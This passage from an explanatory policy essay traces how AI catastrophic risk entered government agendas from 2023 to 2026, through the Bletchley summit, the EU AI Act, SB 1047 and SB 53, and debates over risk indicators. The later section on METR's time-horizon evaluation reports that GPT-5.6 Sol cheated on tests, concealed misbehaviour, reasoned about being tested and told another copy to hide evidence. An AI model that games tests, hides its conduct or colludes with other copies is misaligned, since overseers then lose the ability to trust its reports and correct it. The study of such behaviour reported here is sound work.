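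On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Amodei also signed. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely.

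The organisers wanted the statement to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about these risks, a difficulty that Bachrach and Baratz's silent university teacher also faced. In an announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme. The list of several hundred names showed people who wanted to speak that they would not be alone.

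The statement therefore helped most with standing and legitimacy. The signatories placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already accept as their responsibility. They proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who would have disagreed about what to do.

### How Britain came to hold a summit

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in the same month. They discussed how severe the risk to human existence was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In June Sunak announced a summit for November.

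The Lords committee had already proposed holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to discuss the ethical use of AI. Advocates now attached this five-year-old proposal to a new problem, catastrophic risk, as had happened with the public transport schemes that Kingdon described. Political conditions also favoured a summit, because Sunak had good connections in Silicon Valley and Britain was looking for an international role after leaving the European Union.

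The government also redirected money it had already announced. In spring 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce to build Britain's own AI capability and encourage people to use AI. By the summer the taskforce had a new emphasis on safety and a new head, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the March letter. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

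Meanwhile, specialists were developing a proposal called "frontier AI regulation". Governments would leave most AI companies alone and supervise only the few frontier models (the most capable of their time) that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power in a few firms and rested on speculation about national security. The proposal still appealed to officials because it let them address an enormous danger while regulating only a handful of companies.

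### The executive order, Bletchley and the EU law

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers, but it also required companies to tell the government when they were training a model more advanced than any then in existence, and to share the results of safety tests. These requirements mainly helped with state capacity, since officials can't act on a danger that only private companies can measure. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal basis, which made the matter one of national defence and so avoided much of the argument about legitimacy. A later president could revoke the order, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

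The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. Some Conservatives had objected to inviting China, but Sunak's advisers thought that an agreement without China would mean far less. China and the United States both attended and signed the agreement, which recognised particular risks from frontier models, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Some governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing models, and the participants commissioned a regular scientific report, which Bengio would chair.

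The Bletchley summit contributed most to legitimacy. Countries that agreed on little else accepted in writing that AI risk was a matter for governments, and the scientific report gave experts recognised standing. The summit put AI risk on the governmental agenda, but much less clearly on any decision agenda. In a speech the week before, Sunak had said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, complained that the prime minister had told people of risks that could end their way of life and then declined to act.

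The European Union did act, partly because it already had a bill in progress, a 2021 Commission proposal to regulate particular uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added transparency duties for general-purpose systems, which can serve many uses. Negotiators later added stricter rules for general-purpose models that might pose "systemic risk". France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules in November, partly to protect their own AI companies, but negotiators agreed on them in December. Parliament passed the act in March 2024, and it came into force that August, with enforcement to follow in stages.

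This was the greatest gain for legitimacy in law, because the EU now accepted that governments could have reason to regulate a model itself, whatever its users intended. As with the American defence bill of 2022, adding provisions to legislation already in progress was easier for advocates than starting a new law would have been.

Both the order and the EU act identified the most capable models by how much computation went into training them. The US threshold was 10²⁶ operations and the EU threshold was 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs were growing fourfold every year. At that rate they grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a company whose largest model just crossed the EU threshold in mid-2023 would have crossed the US one in early 2025. A fixed threshold that covered only a handful of models at first would soon cover many more.

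### Who led the debate

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the British government's change in approach to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung argues that the power to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power in policymaking. Events fit her account. Between March and June 2023, ministers went from calling regulation premature to planning a summit on catastrophic risk, although no disaster had occurred.

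Ritchie and colleagues put more weight on continuity, describing a government that became more worried but kept a hands-off approach to regulation. Both accounts can be right if attention and institutions changed but legal duties did not. Ritchie and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung was a leading proponent of frontier regulation, so they write partly as participants.

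The clearest evidence on who spoke comes from Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion articles published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Three academics divided up the 74 and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk (such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential) or no risk.

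| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

(The paper gives slightly different totals for every group except the academics, such as 14 articles by politicians where the columns add up to 12.)

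The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and most of the additional articles about risk concerned short-term harms. Politicians wrote nothing about long-term risk. This differs from the 1980s and 1990s, when research found that Swedish voters followed the parties in their opinions about computers and robots.

Academics led the Swedish debate. Computer scientists contributed to 15 articles, but none of these was about long-term risk. Warnings about it came from mathematicians, economists, philosophers and others, and one mathematician accounted for all four articles from his discipline. The sample is small, and the researchers do not report checking whether two readers would classify an article the same way. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title says that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. She declared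 this, and her colleagues classified those two articles.

Opinion editors also favour people with titles and time to write, and their pages would not record a private meeting with a prime minister. In Britain, Sunak announced the summit only weeks after meeting the chief executives, whereas the March letter had produced no visible change in policy. This suggests direct access mattered more than arguments in newspapers, though Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing happened in the same few weeks and could also have had an effect.

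Journalists don't appear to have taken the lead in raising the risk of extinction. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three prominent American daily newspapers, found that their coverage stressed everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Companies may still have had an advantage in shaping coverage. Well before ChatGPT, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* had found that industry prompted most British articles on AI and supplied more of their sources than any other group.

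In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analyse American coverage and use a survey experiment to study its effects. They randomly vary both the message and who delivers it, so they can separate the influence of the argument from that of the speaker. Their themes are racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The experiment therefore provides evidence on how coverage changes opinion about more immediate harms, but it cannot establish who put extinction risk on the agenda.

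*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the May statement as the most successful warning of its kind at winning public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that the warnings of 2023 increased public interest in regulating AI. In Cobb and Elder's terms, the issue reached governments without the general public taking it up first. Experts and company heads led together, and because they signed the same statement, it is hard to say how much either group would have achieved alone.

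### The dispute over standing

That alliance was also the warnings' greatest weakness, because critics could ask whose interests the warnings served. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives inverted the tobacco industry's method of casting doubt on a proven harm by talking up an unproven one. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms, which could have cost AI companies money. Talk of extinction made those harms look small and suggested that only the people who built such powerful systems could control them.

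The companies' conduct supports part of this. Musk signed the call for a pause while setting up his own AI company. Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's law, though he soon retracted the remark. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, asked why developers who thought their technology so dangerous didn't stop. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May statement to the European Parliament and then, as Kayser-Bril notes, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

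Money from wealthy donors is the other part of the case. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety and paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. It also granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The money could matter even if all of these people were sincere. If donors pay for many researchers to study one danger and few to study another, officials will hear about the first more often and may mistake the number of people raising it for the strength of the evidence.

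Some critics also doubt the scholarship on existential risk from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They found that few dealt with corporate power, politics or the infrastructure on which AI depends. In their view, well-known scientists give the scenarios more legitimacy than the arguments justify.

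In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that several of the people giving the warning are among the field's leading scientists. His main target is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Price points out that Russell, for example, is a Berkeley professor whom the BBC chose to give its 2021 Reith Lectures. He argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss such people with confidence.

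Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he proposes that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. With 8 billion people alive, even that risk amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives. People therefore need to be much more certain to set the danger aside than to examine it.

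Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The engineers were right, even though they worked for a company with a stake in the outcome. But Price concedes that they had designed the part they were warning about, whereas AI researchers are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

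A common objection to Price's principle is that it would let anyone stop a project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from the same experts whose standing is in dispute, so his answer will only persuade people who already trust them. The principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it gives much less guidance on which limits to impose.

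Neither side is wholly disinterested. Price helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy technology investor who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. On the other side, Bareis and colleagues credit political ties between the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with advancing the extinction agenda in Washington. But Andreessen had attacked that agenda in June 2023, in an essay that borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle had observed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they were good for business.

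The comparison is useful regardless of Andreessen's own interest in light regulation, because it explains how sincere scientists and self-interested executives could sign the same sentence. It also means that proving a company's motive does not show whether the danger is real.

The idea of a coordinated industry strategy fits the record less well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, which was aimed at their own work. Meta, one of the largest developers, was absent from the May statement, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed fears of extinction. Hawking and Bostrom had given their warnings in 2014, before OpenAI existed, so companies probably used an argument that others had already made.

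### Testing the displacement claim

The critics' most important claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

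Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with opening sentences, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

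Headlines about AI causing human extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the displacement claim were true, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms.

| Study | Rating of present harms | Change after extinction headlines | Chance of so large a change if there were no real effect (adjusted) |
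|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 1% |
| Second | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| Second | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
| Third | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| Third | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Third | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 71% |
| Third | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 67% |

The last column includes an adjustment for multiple testing because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With 69 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

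Only one of the seven estimates supports displacement. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact. The larger third study did not replicate this. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range for the effect from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

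The participants came from a paid online panel balanced for ideology and sex, so they do not necessarily represent either country. They saw a few headlines once, while voters and officials heard the warnings for months. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

More importantly, the experiments measure public worry, while critics are at least as concerned about legislators' time. A respondent can rate both dangers highly, but each hearing day a committee spends on extinction leaves one fewer for everything else.

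The laws and orders of 2023 give only limited support to the claim that attention to extinction risk displaced action on present harms. The EU kept its rules on uses such as hiring and policing when it added rules for general-purpose models, and Biden's order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as frontier models. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the act a few months after her speech, but the Commission did not propose its main changes to the act until November 2025. Nobody has measured whether officials would have done more about present harms if they had never heard of extinction risk.

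The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit, where Sunak's government built the agenda around frontier models. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that left out the people AI was already affecting. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later said apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But the peers would not rule out a catastrophe, and they noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

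## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over evidence and the indicators of AI risk

By the end of 2023 many governments had accepted in writing that AI might cause a catastrophe, but none had a measure of whether one was becoming more likely. In California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, the governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024, partly for lack of evidence. He signed a much narrower bill a year later.

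### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which, according to Inside Global Tech, would have had to approve later rules on computing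 thresholds and audits.

Opponents said the bill was aimed at imaginary dangers. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill covered, such as shutting down an electric grid, and that the question was whether AI models would make this easier. He presented a future risk as an addition to an existing one, which is easier to grasp than an unprecedented disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by their cost and computation instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Meeting both objections would have meant widening the law to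 cover small models and narrowing it to exempt basic uses. A law based on what each system can do and where people use it could in principle do both, but officials would first need a way to measure the danger.

Newsom rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how fast the technology is developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He therefore accepted that government was responsible for the matter, and asked for an indicator to guide its response. Large technology companies, investors and several senior California Democrats had also opposed the bill, so evidence was probably not his only consideration.

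### What changed in SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on the missing analysis, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. His working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report accepted modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) as evidence, as well as observed harms. This was an important concession to people worried about catastrophe, because a standard that counts only observed harm excludes any disaster that has not happened yet.

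Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the working group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
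| Releasing a model | Illegal if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
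| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), reviewing a draft that July, noted that the bill set no particular standards for the plans. The committee proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law omits them. A company can therefore comply by following a weak plan.

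Brookings reads SB 53 as a first stage, in which the state gathers information that could support stricter rules later. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had criticised reliance on computation in his earlier veto. The main change was to developers' obligations once a model crossed the threshold, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the quality of the indicator. The law partly addresses Newsom's criticism by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with its first recommendations due by January 2027.

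### How much evidence should come before a rule

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers made the case for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on a high standard of evidence, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger might do more harm than good. They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For a biological weapon, that would mean comparing what an attacker could achieve with an AI model and with a search engine.

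In the meantime, they wanted more transparency from developers, tests for dangerous abilities, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They also proposed a blueprint that would list possible findings and match each to a policy response in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help with cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if tests showed that it did.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence depends on who collects it and what they choose to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies may even avoid recording dangers internally, and Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns about engineers' emails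 turning up in lawsuits. Regulators who wait for evidence may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to write.

Casper and colleagues therefore separated substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce information. They listed 15 process rules, including model registration, risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. California's SB 53 later enacted at least five, though some apply only to the largest developers.

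They also recalled the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and pointed out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had not disclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The researchers should have disclosed those interests. Like their critics, however, they wanted more transparency from developers, so the two groups were closer on immediate policy than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagreed more about how firmly to insist on proof before imposing limits.

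The cost of a rule affects how much proof it needs, so the same evidence could reasonably support a cheap rule but not an expensive one. As an invented example, suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a disclosure rule costing $20 million would lower its probability by a hundredth of its current value. The rule pays for itself if that probability is above 0.2% (0.2% × 1/100 × $1 trillion = $20 million). If a ban on releasing certain models cost $50 billion and halved the probability, the disaster would have to be at least 10% likely to justify the ban.

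The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether anyone can supply the probability. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, calls estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate a prediction. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2024 article with 16 others. But even if it never estimates the probability, a government that rejects the cheap rule in the example because of its cost is acting as though the probability were below 0.2%.

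In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work and people can decide how much control to give a machine. They recommend resilience, meaning protections that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, over restricting who can have powerful models. On this view, a model's abilities in a laboratory are a poor guide to danger, and officials would learn more from watching where people let AI act without supervision. This is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which adopt new systems cautiously. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since an attacker does not need the victim to adopt anything, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders will have AI too.

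The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio leads, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". The Assembly Committee quoted the report's warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities increased suddenly. The report gave legislators a respectable reason to act before the evidence was complete, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough to justify acting.

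After SB 53, opponents of state regulation continued to appeal to evidence. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, objected that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act used rigid thresholds although experts were unsure how large the risks were. Frazier, a law scholar who wants Congress to stop states from enforcing laws based on remote possibilities of disaster, proposed instead that a federal centre should commission reports on AI. Yet SB 53 is mostly a law for collecting information of the kind the centre would need for its reports.

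### How a number defines a problem

As Kingdon observed, an indicator can help turn a condition into a problem. The choice of what to count also frames that problem. For example, people will tend to look to manufacturers for a solution if a government publishes road deaths by model of car, but to the police if it publishes them by the driver's blood alcohol level, even though both sets of figures can be correct.

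People concerned about AI have relied mainly on four kinds of number.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who measures it | Where governments or debaters have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that go into training a model | The developer | The EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order, SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Task length | The length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time | METR, a non-profit that tests models with developers' cooperation | Debates about how fast AI is improving, and assessments of new models |
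| Incident counts | Events that meet a chosen definition of an AI failure | Developers, who must report some incidents to governments; researchers, who collect others from the news | SB 53 and the EU's AI Act |
| Expert forecasts | The probability that specialists assign to an outcome | Survey researchers | The warnings of 2023 and the US law on global catastrophic risk |

Using training compute as an indicator frames AI risk as a matter of very large models and the few companies that can afford them. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is a major advantage. Under SB 53, officials reviewing the definition of a frontier model must consider whether developers can make this estimate in advance and whether outsiders could verify the compute figure.

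But compute measures what goes into a model, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and later adjustments, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions, though using more at that stage can also improve its results. Bommasani and colleagues found "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's act. Casper and colleagues defended thresholds as perhaps the only practical option until governments can test models well themselves. They added that a badly placed threshold for a reporting rule does little harm because it would only make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That addresses the concern about covering too many models, but a dangerous model below the threshold would still go unreported.

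Incident counts are the indicator most like the road deaths that made seat belts a political issue, and they direct attention to companies' mistakes and safeguards. Their weakness is that they depend on how an incident is defined, and the California legislature narrowed that definition as SB 53 progressed. The July 2025 draft counted any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, so stealing a frontier model's weights would not be a reportable incident under that part of the law if the thief had not yet used them.

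Similarly, the draft counted any case in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. The final law adds that the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge this, when it decides whether to file a report. Legislators had a reason to narrow the definition, since many minor reports could hide a serious one. But they also excluded many near misses, the only incidents that could give warning before a catastrophe. California's first yearly total could therefore be low even if developers had recorded many worrying events, and the low total might reassure the public.

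A rising incident count could also mislead. Companies that look harder for failures will find more of them, and if incidents double while the use of AI quadruples, the rate per use halves. California's emergency services office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies and officials will therefore usually know of incidents before the public does, so the incidents will rarely meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

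Of the four, only expert forecasts directly address the probability of a catastrophe. But their value depends on the experts' standing, which was disputed in the arguments over the 2023 warnings. When opinion is divided, one person's change of mind can also move the median a long way. If six of eleven experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other five put it at 30%, the median is 1%. If one of the six switches to 30%, the median becomes 30%.

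More facts may not bring such groups together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, and two people checked a sample of the results. The researchers identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. They then compared the arguments behind these conclusions in pairs and found that opposing speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed on what AI could do at the time, but differed on how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

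Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and people do not always give their real reasons. Still, if the disagreement is mainly about the future, measuring today's models more precisely will settle only part of it. Repeating the measurements over time would help more, because the results would show whose forecasts were right.

### One model, three answers

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at such a series. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

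chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model succeeds on about 91% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and a third of tasks twice as long. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

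In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

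METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 40 hours. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model passes the 50% mark at 40 hours only under the last rule.

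None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work. Counting it as success treats skill at finding the answers as skill at the task. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, but it may well cheat more when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the range is almost 900 times the lower end. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

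A legislator could still learn something from the evaluation. The cheating is evidence that a leading model would break rules to get a better score, and METR also noted incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model concealed misbehaviour. The evaluation also suggests that such tests are becoming inadequate for the strongest models, which would support spending public money on better tests. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI's abilities, so a legislator who relied on it would be relying partly on the company's own data.

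The legislator could not tell from the figures whether progress had sped up. An earlier METR evaluation gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is about 4 times as long under the usual rule and at least 100 times as long if cheating counts as success. The tasks all involved software, so the legislator also could not say that the model was able to do 11 hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's work. The legislator could not work out the probability of a disaster from the figures either.

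Task length would also be hard to use in a law at this point. If a statute required a government licence for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the estimate of 11.3 hours but would need a licence under the estimates of 71 or 270. The company would have reason to argue for the usual rule for counting cheating, and its critics for another. The statute would have to define cheating before anyone could enforce it. The developer might also be able to influence the result, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

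A fall in detected cheating could mean that a model had become safer or that it had become better at hiding what it did. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had caught it. If future models showed much less of it, METR said, it might become more concerned, because they could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

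The evaluation was also less independent than a government inspection would be. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

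### The comparison with ozone

The scientists who reported the loss of Antarctic ozone in 1985 had a much better measuring instrument than AI evaluators have. They measured the ozone overhead by how much it absorbed certain wavelengths of sunlight, and their station had kept records since the 1950s. Unusual readings caused trouble there too, as NASA's software had flagged very low satellite values as possible errors. Researchers could check those values against readings from the ground, because every instrument measured the same gas. If OpenAI gave it access, a second laboratory could repeat METR's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and find exactly the same behaviour, but it would still have to decide whether cheating counts as success.

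The amount of ozone was also closely tied to the harm people feared, whereas a longer time horizon might make a disaster more likely or might only mean that a model had become a more useful programmer. Unlike ozone, a model may also behave differently when it is being measured. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

The Montreal Protocol limited ozone loss indirectly, by restricting CFCs, which governments could count at the factory. Legislators now use a similar proxy, training compute, to decide which AI models to regulate. With ozone, though, scientists could keep measuring the ozone layer to check whether the limits were strict enough, and governments tightened them several times as the results came in. California will review its compute threshold every year, but its officials have no comparable measurement of the danger with which to judge whether 10²⁶ operations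 is too high or too low.

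## 2023 to 2026: what governments became able to do

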